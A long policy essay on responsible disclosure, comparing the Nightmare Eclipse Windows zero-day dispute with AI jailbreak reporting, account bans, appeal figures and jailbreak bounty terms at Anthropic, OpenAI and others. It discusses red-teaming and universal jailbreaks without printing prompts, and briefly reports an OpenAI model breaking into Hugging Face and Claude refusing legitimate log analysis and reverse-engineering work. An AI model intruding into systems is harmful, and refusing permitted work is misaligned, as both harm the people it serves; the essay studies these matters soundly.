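In April 2026, someone calling themselves Nightmare Eclipse began publishing "zero-days", flaws the maker hasn't patched yet, in Microsoft's Windows and its antivirus program, Defender. By late May they had published six, each with working attack code. The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases ‘never justifiable’ as researcher threatens to drop more* reported that attackers had already used the first three in break-ins, according to Microsoft's advisories.

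Microsoft wrote in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that nobody had shared the details with it before release and that publishing attack code for unpatched flaws was "never justifiable". It added that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers "and those that enable their criminal activity". Many researchers took this as a threat against people who publish flaws.

Nightmare Eclipse gave a different version of events, saying Microsoft had deleted the account used for reporting bugs, withheld bounty payments and removed a credit from an advisory. In a post quoted by The Hacker News (2026), the researcher also accused the company of refusing to communicate. According to Simpson, Nightmare Eclipse said that Microsoft had received reports of the flaws before publication, which Microsoft flatly denied. A Microsoft spokesperson told CPO Magazine that the company doesn't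 remove accounts from its reporting portal and that it couldn't confirm which account the researcher meant. Outsiders can't settle these points without the correspondence.

Microsoft's attempt to cut off the researcher's access achieved little. GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, banned the account on 23 May. Nightmare Eclipse moved the code to GitLab, a rival site, which blocked the new account three days later. On 29 May, Nightmare Eclipse wrote that other researchers had been in touch and that some "just literally gave me free vulnerabilities". The Stack described the post as a show of solidarity. If the claim is true, the threat diverted flaws that Microsoft might otherwise have received through its own bounty.

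Katie Moussouris, who designed Microsoft's first bug bounty, said publishing a zero-day wasn't ideal but keeping quiet about a flaw was far worse. She said threats from companies drive researchers to keep quiet. On 1 June, Microsoft said it had "no intention to pursue action" against people who find and publish flaws, The Record reported in *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*. Microsoft kept the option of working with the police when someone breaks the law and harms customers. Simpson, a former federal prosecutor, thought Microsoft should have made that distinction from the start.

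In September, Nightmare Eclipse announced that he was Abdelhamid Naceri, who had worked in the part of Microsoft that handles reports of flaws. For several months before that, he had appeared to be an independent bug hunter in a quarrel with the company. According to his account, which Burnel (2026) summarises in *Windows Zero-Days*, Microsoft dismissed him after telling him in September 2024 that it suspected him of sharing information about a vulnerability with outsiders, but it never gave him any details. He turned down a final offer of €55,000 plus a year's salary, sued in a Cologne labour court, lost, and spent more than $200,000 on the case. By Burnel's count, he had published ten Windows exploits by then.

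Naceri now said his campaign "was never about the bounties" and that he was protesting his dismissal, though in May he had listed unpaid bounties among his grievances. A company that went by those earlier posts might have concluded that paying him would end the dispute. He had also written that he could have made "some insane cash" by selling one of the flaws, so he was apparently willing to give up money to hurt Microsoft. A larger bounty or the loss of an account would make little difference to someone in that position.

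His later behaviour doesn't fit a protest against one employer either. SecurityWeek's *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits* described releases aimed at those three companies and Kaspersky, none of which had any part in his dismissal. In November, he published another Windows flaw, and TechSpot's *New Windows zero-day turns Microsoft's own security fix into a path* (2026) noted that he had posted the code on GitHub. He released it on the day of Microsoft's monthly security updates, so customers would probably wait about four weeks for a fix.

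The case is therefore weak evidence of how discoverers generally respond to punishment, since few of them are former employees who have lost a lawsuit against the company. The reaction of researchers who had no connection with his dismissal is more informative. They complained publicly about their own treatment, and Microsoft changed its message within days.

### How common is legal fear?

The Microsoft dispute and the Hotz lawsuit are famous partly because they are unusual. A survey gives a better idea of how ordinary researchers feel. In 2016, a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, published the answers of roughly 400 security researchers who had responded to an online questionnaire. Simpson cites its main results:

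| Response | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Generally use some form of coordinated disclosure | 92% |
| Expect regular updates from the company after reporting | 70% |
| Might decline to work with a company because of the threat of legal action | 60% |

Many of the people who worried about legal action must still have been reporting flaws privately. The 60% figure describes a reason that researchers might avoid a company, not how often they had done so or whether they then published the flaw or kept quiet. HackerOne's survey comes closer to measuring behaviour because it counted researchers who had withheld a flaw, but it combined legal fear with the lack of a disclosure policy.

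In the NTIA survey, researchers who had gone public mostly blamed a breakdown in communication, and most did not expect to be paid. Replying regularly may therefore be a cheaper way to keep reports private than raising bounties. However, the respondents were volunteers, and people who complete a government-backed questionnaire about disclosure are probably more cooperative than average. People also tend to blame the company for their own choice to publish.

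Companies sometimes act as researchers fear. Simpson describes a 2020 dispute over Voatz, a mobile voting app used in several US elections. After MIT researchers found flaws in the app, Voatz denied the findings and withdrew its legal protection for independent researchers. Some of those involved said that it had also reported a researcher to the FBI. HackerOne then removed the company from its platform, so Voatz lost a channel for future reports by breaking its promise.

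### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A company that buys a report of a software flaw can usually fix that flaw permanently, but some fixes fail or are undone. Nguyen told Vice that he found the same flaw on the PlayStation 4 and, two years later, on the PlayStation 5, apparently because Sony had undone its patch while moving to a newer operating system. The French site Developpez reported in *Après que Microsoft a menacé d'intenter une action en justice* that Naceri said Microsoft's June fix for a flaw he had found did not work, and that he released a new exploit for it. Burnel describes another exploit, in September, that got around the patch for Naceri's new exploit.

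This kind of failure is much more common with AI jailbreaks. A software flaw is typically a specific mistake in the code that an engineer can find and correct. A jailbreak works because of how a model responds to a huge range of wording, so a provider that blocks one version may leave many similar ones working. A report therefore gives the provider less lasting protection than it gives Sony, unless the provider uses it to fix the whole group of related prompts. The discoverer's help in checking the fix is thus more valuable than it would be for a console.

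A jailbreak developed on one company's AI model can also work on another's, whereas an attack on a PlayStation rarely works on a Switch. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues developed jailbreaks on small open models and tried them on commercial ones. The jailbreaks worked on up to 87.9% of harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but on only 2.1% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. Sony could agree to the publication of an attack once it had fixed its own console, but an AI provider that agrees to publication after fixing its own model may expose a competitor that has not heard about the jailbreak.

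Another difference makes Sony's approach easier for AI providers to copy. A console owner can refuse an update and keep an old flaw working for years, so Nguyen's exploits were useful to hobbyists even after the patch. Users of a hosted model can't refuse an update, so publishing a jailbreak after it is patched should harm an AI provider less than publishing exploits after a patch harmed Sony, if the fix covers the jailbreak's variants and other companies have had time to act.

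Bans should also have more effect on AI jailbreakers than they would have had on Naceri or Hotz, who could study Windows or a PlayStation at home without an account. But an exploit for a modern console takes rare skills and often months of work, while many more people can try to jailbreak a chatbot. Sony could reach agreements with most of the hackers who mattered because they were a small group of experts. An AI provider has to deal with a much larger and less stable group, many of whom have never heard of coordinated disclosure.

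The harm also differs. A public console jailbreak mostly costs the maker and game studios sales, so Sony could tolerate a good deal of publication in return for earlier reports. Most AI jailbreaks do little damage too, but a universal one that gives useful help with a biological weapon could hurt people who have never used the product. For that small group of jailbreaks, the console makers' record offers little guidance on how much publication a provider can safely allow.

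## What do account bans achieve?

A ban usually begins when monitoring software flags an account's requests as a likely breach of the provider's rules. The provider can then warn the user, suspend the account or close it. OpenAI warns users only for certain kinds of violation. According to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Anthropic counts violations across a customer's whole account when the customer connects its own software to Claude. One tester's prompts can therefore lead to a warning for everyone who shares the account.

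Once the provider closes an account, the user can no longer chat with the model, and any software that depends on the account stops working. The user may also lose access to saved work. Anthropic lets people with banned personal accounts log in to export their data, although it may restrict the export depending on the violation. An assistant professor of education who lost an OpenAI account in July 2026 complained in the forum post *Victim of the False-Positive Deactivation Wave, Without Even a Prior Notice* that exporting data required the login OpenAI had just disabled. The professor reported losing access to years of academic work and a sick parent's health records.

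A banned user can appeal to OpenAI through a link in its notice or an online form, and to Anthropic through a form reached by logging in to the account. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of seven AI companies, and Anthropic was not one of the three.

The provider also has to stop the banned person from coming back. Midjourney blocked credit cards and email addresses. OpenAI blocked new registrations when it acted against a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (2026). Someone with a different email address and card may still be able to sign up. Banned users can also switch to a rival provider or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without an account.

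### What a ban costs different people

Bans make it more expensive to search for jailbreaks by trial and error. If a new account costs c and lasts n attempts before the provider closes it, bans add c/n to the cost of each attempt. A hypothetical jailbreak seller who pays $2 for an account that lasts 50 attempts spends 4 cents per attempt, or $120 for a search that takes 3,000 attempts. If stricter registration raises the price of an account to $20, and the provider closes accounts after five attempts, the same search costs $12,000. Bans therefore add more to the cost of a search when the provider closes accounts sooner and makes them harder to replace.

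Some abusers replace their accounts before anyone bans them. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* describes malware developers who signed up to ChatGPT with temporary email addresses, used each account for a single session, and abandoned it. Closing an abandoned account has no effect on its owner. If a provider bans a stolen account, such as one of those Storm-2139 used, the thief loses little, but the paying customer loses access.

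A researcher who publishes under their own name can't return so easily after a ban. Any result they publish from a second account would be evidence that they had evaded the ban, which would weaken their claim to be acting in good faith. Without access, they can't check whether the provider's fix works, and perhaps can't finish unrelated projects that use the same model. Their colleagues may be affected too, because Anthropic sometimes puts a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, including members whose own accounts are in good standing.

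The threat of a ban can be enough to change what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues, drawing on their own experience and informal talks with others in the field, described people who chose milder topics to avoid trouble or shared findings only with close contacts. A provider that bans one researcher may therefore hear less about the most dangerous flaws, since those are the riskiest to test for.

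A hobbyist who jailbreaks chatbots for fun on a free account can sign up again the same evening after a ban. But one who uses the same paid account for jailbreaking and for work may lose more than a researcher would, and has no institution to argue their case.

Bans tend to hurt honest people the most and professional sellers the least. Identity checks at registration would narrow the gap, because a verified account is harder to replace, but sellers can still steal or buy other people's verified accounts.

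### Bans and warnings that users disputed

Most of what outsiders know about individual bans comes from the people who lost their accounts, so the suspensions that Longpre and colleagues listed at four AI companies are hard to check. They withheld the details of most cases to protect the suspended researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell what those researchers had done or why the companies acted. They reported that Midjourney suspended people most often and that OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules.

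The exception is Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who showed that Midjourney's model reproduced copyrighted images. He told VentureBeat that the company had banned him three times, costing him nearly $300, and that the first ban came within eight hours of his investigating and posting the results. The timing suggests that Midjourney reacted to the publicity, but generating the images could have triggered the ban by itself.

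In September 2024, OpenAI warned a wider group of users. It had just released o1, a model that works through a problem in hidden steps before answering. Users who tried to get at those steps received emails telling them to stop or risk losing access to the model, and some said they were warned merely for mentioning its "reasoning trace". One recipient, Marco Figueroa, ran Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in generative AI, including jailbreaks, and complained that the warning got in the way of safety testing. These reports come from users' posts, but they are consistent with OpenAI's stated policy of keeping the steps hidden. One of the company's reasons for that policy was competitive advantage, so the warnings protected its business as well as its safeguards.

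Pliny the Prompter (also known as Pliny the Liberator), who had posted the GPT-4o jailbreak on launch day, announced in April 2025 that OpenAI had banned the account. OpenAI restored it the same day. An automated system may have closed the account and an employee reopened it, or OpenAI may have responded to the attention; it isn't clear from Pliny's posts which happened. Either way, a well-known discoverer could reach the company quickly in a way that ordinary customers can't. The reversal also left onlookers unsure whether OpenAI tolerated public jailbreaking or had made an exception.

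In the summer of 2026, many users who described no jailbreaking said that OpenAI had banned them. The company admitted one mistake, a fault that had caused "some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", in a status notice of 5 June copied in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026). More complaints followed around 25 June, several from users who said that OpenAI had accused them of "Cyber Abuse". Some linked their bans to a fault the company acknowledged that day, but OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) concerned cancelled subscriptions and did not mention bans.

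Several of those users, including the assistant professor, said they had already passed Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's scheme for verifying people who do security work. The professor's notice gave no explanation beyond "Cyber Abuse", and OpenAI rejected the appeal 2 hours and 21 minutes after acknowledging it. In the forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, another user reported a rejection within ten minutes. An OpenAI employee replied in the thread that the team was investigating. OpenAI eventually apologized to one verified user and restored their account, but only as a free account. The user had paid for a subscription less than three weeks before the ban, and said the experience had put them off subscribing again.

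OpenAI stood by some bans. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, an employee told a user that specialists had reviewed the case by hand. Forum readers can't see the account records that the company can, so a confident complaint is weak evidence that a ban was wrong. An apology from the company is much better evidence, though most of these apologies are known only from users' posts.

There is better evidence for the October dispute over reverse engineering, in which @log4j lost an account for eleven days. The evidence that OpenAI restored the account is his screenshot of its email, which, as 凤凰网 noted, did not mention reverse engineering or any change of policy. But an OpenAI employee had already said publicly that the company did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, its coding agent. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, identified him as Tarun Gogineni and found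 other users who said that OpenAI had warned them or restricted their accounts.

VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the earliest of those complaints to 12 October, when a user said that OpenAI had closed their four-year-old account after they tried a reverse-engineering tool with Codex. On 2 November, a week after Gogineni said that a fix was coming, a developer reported a "Cyber Abuse" warning for a security review of their own code. OpenAI has not said how many accounts it closed by mistake. Anthropic's users complained about Claude refusing the same kind of work, but VPNLab found no reports that they had lost accounts over it. A mistaken refusal does much less harm than a mistaken ban, because it stops one task and the user keeps the account.

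### What the ban and appeal figures show

Anthropic publishes ban totals every six months. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 in its next update, and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 in its January 2026 update. The campaign site No AI Lockout repeats Anthropic's appeal figures for that last period in *Public Data. Public Sources*. The latest numbers, in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), are far higher.

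| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't give the reasons for its bans, and the total includes people it banned for signing up from countries it doesn't serve. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 11.4 million banned accounts were connected to jailbreaks, or how many belonged to people who had discovered one.

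OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives worldwide figures for government requests and child safety reports, but no worldwide total for bans, appeals or reversals. The company reports its moderation within the European Union separately. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, those figures count warnings as suspensions, so the number of suspensions doesn't show how many people lost access.

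The number of bans Anthropic reverses is a rough minimum for the number it issues by mistake. It reversed 42,000 in the first half of 2026, and each of those was an error unless the company was forgiving someone who had broken the rules. The rise in the reversal rate from 3.3% to 10.6% may mean that Anthropic banned more people wrongly, that reviewers became more lenient, or that a different mix of people appealed.

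About 96% of banned users never appealed, so a low reversal rate can't show that their bans were right. If Anthropic had been wrong about them as often as about those who appealed, it would have banned about 1.2 million people by mistake. The true number is probably well below that, since a spammer with hundreds of accounts has little reason to appeal over any of them. But some innocent people don't appeal either, and may have moved to another provider or worry that an appeal would draw attention to tests that did break the rules. Discoverers are especially likely to worry about this, because they usually have broken the rules, whatever their reasons.

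The rate also depends on who reviews the appeal. At Anthropic, the department that enforces the rules also reviews appeals. Reviewers who see only the flagged transcript, without the reason behind it, may repeat the original mistake.

Appeals on social media and shopping sites in the European Union give some idea of how much it matters who reviews a decision. Users there have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms, which have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. Maynard found in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that the largest platforms reversed 39% in the second half of 2025, ranging from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Outside bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the same period and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them.

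People who take a dispute to an outside body probably have stronger cases than average, and platforms may lose some cases because evidence is missing. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of its account suspension cases, platforms can't or won't hand over the content that led to the suspension. Most of the European figures also concern individual posts and product listings, so we can't infer from them what Anthropic's reversal rate should be. They do show that a company's own reversal rate is a poor guide to what an independent reviewer would decide.

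### What bans do well

Bans are most useful against ongoing misuse. The malware developers with the single-session accounts were using ChatGPT to improve a program that stole passwords and other login data from web browsers. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that it detected them despite their efforts to hide, closed every account it had linked to the activity, and worked with a code-hosting site to take down the malware. OpenAI needed no court order to do this, whereas Microsoft needed one to seize the Storm-2139 website.

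Linking the accounts mattered more here than closing individual ones. A provider that recognises the same payment details, code or working habits across disposable accounts can cut off a whole group at once, but it will always be late if it treats each account as a separate case. Nimmo (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, counted more than 40 abusive networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024. The count includes only cases that OpenAI chose to report, and it doesn't measure how many people came back under new names.

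Banning an account quickly matters most when the possible harm is severe. If someone is getting detailed help with a biological weapon, the provider should ban them before it fixes the jailbreak or finds out whether they are a researcher, because it can't take back any instructions it gives in the meantime. If the person turns out to be innocent, the provider can restore their account.

This argument supports acting fast more than it supports keeping the account closed. A temporary suspension stops the misuse just as quickly and leaves time to ask the user what they were doing. Once the provider has fixed the jailbreak, a permanent ban is useful mainly if the person is likely to misuse another one. That is reasonable to assume about someone who sold access, but there is less reason to assume it about someone who reported the jailbreak.

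Bans are also partly meant to deter people from looking for jailbreaks. A provider that never banned anyone would let people try thousands of prompts against its safeguards for the price of a subscription. Even honest testing makes abuse harder to spot, so a provider has some reason to insist that people test only through an approved programme. That reason is much stronger when the programme is open to newcomers and covers the kind of testing they want to do.

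### Where banned users go

Longpre and colleagues observed that much of the research they knew of used Meta's Llama 2, partly because researchers could download and test it without risking an account. Koebler reported in 404 Media on a similar move among people who reverse-engineer their own devices. One of them, security researcher Matt Brown, told the site he was buying hardware to run models at home because the big companies' rules could change without warning. According to VPNLab, Brown had already used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to examine the gas monitor on his propane tank and found hidden Bluetooth commands.

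Organisations have also switched models. 凤凰网 reports that after an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's investigators tried to analyse the attack with Claude. Claude's safeguards treated the attack logs as an attack and blocked much of the work, so the investigators ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to reconstruct about 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

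These people had legitimate work to do and mostly left because of refusals or the fear of a ban, so their choices may be weak evidence of what discoverers do after an actual ban. Hobbyists who want to show that ChatGPT's safeguards fail have to test ChatGPT, so if they return at all after a ban, it will probably be under a new name. Abusers who only want the output have more reason to change models, since they can use any model that will provide it. Running a capable model at home still takes a powerful computer and some skill, which should discourage casual abusers more than organised ones.

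A banned researcher who switches to an open-weight model may do equally good work, but the original provider learns less about its own safeguards. A banned abuser who switches stops harming people through that provider's model, but may do the same harm with a model that no company monitors. If the other model is less capable, the ban has still done some good.

Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured this kind of displacement in a 2021 study of two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became much less active, but in one, the members who moved showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation. Bans may likewise reduce the number of people who jailbreak models but leave a more determined group. The comparison is loose, however, because a banned forum loses its audience, while someone can jailbreak a model alone.

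The cases of Brown and Hugging Face are anecdotes, so they can't show what share of banned discoverers return, change models or give up. AI providers are in the best position to find out. They could record how often payment details or working habits from a banned account reappear in a new one, and compare that with how often people they only warned try again. Tracking people who move to a rival would require the companies to share data about their users, and would still miss people who switch to a model they run at home.

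## What do jailbreak bounties pay for, and on what terms?

A bug bounty gives someone who finds a jailbreak a reason to stay in touch with the provider, but only if it covers what they found. Anthropic and OpenAI advertise their largest jailbreak rewards for universal jailbreaks that get a model to answer dangerous questions about biology. Both companies pay only people they have accepted into a programme, who must sign an NDA. Most jailbreaks posted on social media would earn nothing under these terms.

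### From application to payment

Anthropic runs its biological-risk programme through HackerOne. Under the terms it had published by May 2026, researchers can apply at any time, and those it accepts receive an invitation. They then open a new account on Claude's developer console with a HackerOne email alias. The account gives them free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model, with the same classifiers that ordinary customers face, and they may use that copy only for authorised testing. Anthropic therefore knows from the start that the account belongs to a tester and doesn't have to work out afterwards why someone was asking about pathogens.

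Accepted participants also receive a set of harmful biological questions. A jailbreak has to draw out detailed answers across the set. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy and pays on a sliding scale, up to the $35,000 maximum. The grading rubric is internal, and Anthropic decides at its "sole criteria and discretion", so participants can't work out in advance how much a partial success would pay.

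Because the questions are fixed, a grader can test whether a jailbreak is universal. *State of Jailbreaks*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. If participants chose their own questions, they could pick easy ones and claim that a jailbreak was universal even if it failed on everything dangerous.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set a narrower test. Its April 2026 terms required participants to find one prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biological safety questions, starting from an empty chat and without setting off moderation. Only the desktop version of Codex was in scope. The first person to succeed would receive $25,000, and OpenAI might pay smaller amounts for partial success.

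On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, leaving GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope. OpenAI said it would tell participants about later changes, so outsiders may not know which model the bounty currently covers.

OpenAI now advertises a larger bounty than Anthropic, but its offer isn't necessarily better for a researcher. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, so two people who find different ones can both earn a reward. Under OpenAI's April terms, a researcher could lose the $25,000 bounty to someone who submitted a different prompt first. OpenAI didn't say in its July announcement whether this can still happen.

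### What the NDAs cover

Anthropic lets participants say publicly that the programme exists and that they are in it. Its NDA covers jailbreaks, whether or not they have been fixed, as well as the test questions, classifier details, information about the models and the names of other participants. A final clause covers any other information related to the programme.

Some of this secrecy has an obvious purpose, because publishing the questions would give people a list of dangerous things to ask and let someone prepare a jailbreak that worked only on those questions. Other participants may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

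But the restrictions mostly bind participants. Anthropic may use, store, share and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and "without further obligation". So it could describe a participant's jailbreak in a research paper while the participant still needed permission to talk about it. Anthropic also doesn't promise in the terms to credit participants.

OpenAI's April NDA covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. A participant who thought OpenAI had graded a jailbreak unfairly would be forbidden to publish their correspondence with the company, which makes it harder for other researchers to learn whether it pays fairly. Outsiders had a similar problem in Microsoft's quarrel with Nightmare Eclipse, where they couldn't tell who was right without the correspondence.

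OpenAI's terms, like Anthropic's, give no date after which participants may publish.

### How Anthropic's offers changed

Before August 2024, Anthropic had an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes another bounty, announced that month, for safeguards Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic said it hoped to open the programme more widely later. In the meantime, anyone else could report a safety problem by email, but the company didn't offer to pay for these reports.

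| Offer | Top reward | Dangerous subjects covered | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $15,000 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks | Invited researchers |
| February 2025 | $20,000 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The public |
| May 2025 | $25,000 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Invited researchers |
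| Terms in May 2026 | $35,000 | Biological threats | Accepted applicants |

In its first test of the classifiers, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all ten. It estimated that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task over two months, an average of about 16 hours each. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

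The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had a different result. It had eight levels, each with a question that participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level using different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal one. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, another with a borderline universal one, and two more with several separate jailbreaks.

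Anthropic paid those four teams $55,000, although the two advertised prizes totaled only $30,000, so it evidently chose to reward people who hadn't come first. That was sensible, since a second team's method may reveal a weakness that the first team's did not.

A week of public testing found what two months of invited testing had missed. This doesn't prove that public contests work better, because the first test used a prototype of the classifiers and a different set of questions. But a company that had stopped after the first test might have trusted its safeguards too much.

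Anthropic made its bounty invitation-only again in May 2025, saying that a smaller group would let it give participants timely feedback (Anthropic, 2025). Participants tested updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before Anthropic deployed them, and moved on to Claude Opus 4 when that programme ended. Anthropic also began to accept reports from people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media and other public sites.

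The top reward more than doubled between August 2024 and May 2026, while the range of subjects narrowed. Earning money from the programme may still have become harder. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, describes tests of two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. If a universal jailbreak took anything like 40 times as long to find, a reward a little over twice as large would pay much less per hour.

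### Reporting a cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

When the US government lifted its export controls on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic announced a new HackerOne channel for security researchers to report potential cyber jailbreaks of the model. The company was also setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day.

This channel is a better fit than the biological programme for someone who already has a jailbreak, since Anthropic invites people to send in what they have found. Neither this announcement nor Anthropic's post setting out its draft severity scale mentions a reward, an application or an NDA, so reports appear to be unpaid. A discoverer should still read the channel's own rules before submitting, because an announcement that doesn't mention an NDA doesn't thereby give permission to publish.

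Anthropic's draft scale gives some idea of which reports the company will take seriously. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide, Anthropic classes it as informational and ignores the other scores. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

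If a discoverer keeps a jailbreak for a few months, it may therefore become less severe on Anthropic's scale, even if it works as well as ever. Anthropic can't lower a score, but it can raise one when the formula understates the danger, for instance because Anthropic has no quick way to block the technique. The draft doesn't set payments for any severity level. It also excludes techniques that only make Claude reveal its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation starts, because Anthropic publishes these.

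### Programmes that exclude jailbreaks

OpenAI announced a separate Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, though *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates its start to July 2025. The programme mostly rewards people who show that an AI agent can cause material harm, for example by ignoring limits on its actions or obeying instructions an attacker has planted in a web page. It doesn't reward people for getting a model to produce forbidden content.

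OpenAI's reason, quoted in the forum post, is that such cases are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". An open-ended bounty could commit a provider to paying for endless variations of the same prompt. The post's author replies that companies should at least accept reports of jailbreaks that produce dangerous information.

OpenAI's own biological bounty supports that reply. The company excludes jailbreaks from one programme but offers $50,000 for them in another, where it limits the number of payments by choosing the subject, questions and participants. The difficulty of fixing jailbreaks is therefore a good reason not to pay for every piece of forbidden content, but a poor reason to reject all jailbreak bounties.

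When the post appeared, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust. Other possible explanations are that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which is right because the company doesn't publish which reports it accepted or why.

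OpenAI also requires a reported problem to occur at least half the time. The author objects that a terrorist group would need to succeed only once. A jailbreak that works on 10% of attempts has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, if the attempts are independent and the provider doesn't ban the account first. But a low threshold makes reports harder to check, because a reviewer who tries a jailbreak a few times and fails can't tell whether it is unreliable or invented. For the most dangerous subjects, OpenAI could accept a lower success rate if the discoverer supplied a record of every attempt.

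According to the same post, Google's bounty for AI products pays up to $20,000 for problems such as an AI system leaking a user's private data or taking harmful actions on an attacker's behalf. It explicitly excludes jailbreaks that make a model break Google's content rules. The author argues that Google, like OpenAI, should pay for jailbreaks when the content is dangerous.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared seven companies' bounties for universal jailbreaks. Meta paid only for privacy and security flaws, such as ways of extracting a model's training data. xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu had no bounty for universal jailbreaks. Some of these entries may be out of date. For example, the institute listed no payments at OpenAI, which was offering $25,000 by April 2026.

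For most people who find a jailbreak, whether they can earn money from it depends more on whose model it works on and which subject it gets the model to help with than on how clever it is. Someone whose technique works on both Claude and Grok may be able to apply to a paid programme at Anthropic but have no way to get paid by SpaceXAI.

### Selling a jailbreak to 0DIN

Someone who finds a jailbreak can also report it to a third party. 0DIN, the Mozilla bounty programme that Marco Figueroa ran, pays people who report jailbreaks, leaks of training data and attacks that plant instructions for a model to follow. It pays more for findings with greater severity and impact.

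0DIN also keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks, tries them on new models, and offers companies a scanner for testing AI systems. A report about one provider's model can therefore help 0DIN test another's. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of the catalogued jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last number is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing.

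The fall from 130 to 11 suggests Anthropic's defences improved considerably. It also means a jailbreak can be in 0DIN's catalogue and still work on newer models, so selling one there doesn't guarantee that a provider will fix it.

Hall's figures are less useful for judging how dangerous the 11 jailbreaks were, because he doesn't describe what they got Fable 5 to produce. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that another outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on the model and got no help with harmful cyber requests. Both results could be right if 0DIN's jailbreaks worked on milder requests or were not among those 30. Hall was also writing on the blog of an organisation with a scanner to promote. He blamed the suspension on a viral jailbreak by Pliny, whereas Anthropic traced it to the Amazon researchers' report.

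0DIN resembles the flaw-buying businesses that worried Kannan and Telang, though nothing in Hall's post suggests that it leaks what it buys. Its main attraction for discoverers is that they don't have to wait for the provider to accept them. But 0DIN can't authorise anyone to test another company's model, so the provider could still ban the accounts they used.

### Why a bounty that finds nothing is weak evidence

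Providers use bounty results to argue that their safeguards work. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had spent 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against its newer classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. When it released Fable 5 in June, it said external testers had found none in over 1,000 hours, a claim The Decoder repeated.

According to the system card, the 1,000 hours of attacks were on Claude Opus 4.8, not Fable 5, behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's but not identical. Anthropic and the security startup Gray Swan ran two competitions, one public and one private, and the hours come from the public one. Anthropic estimated them from about 100,000 attempts. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but two of them succeeded on single tasks, both among the simpler ones.

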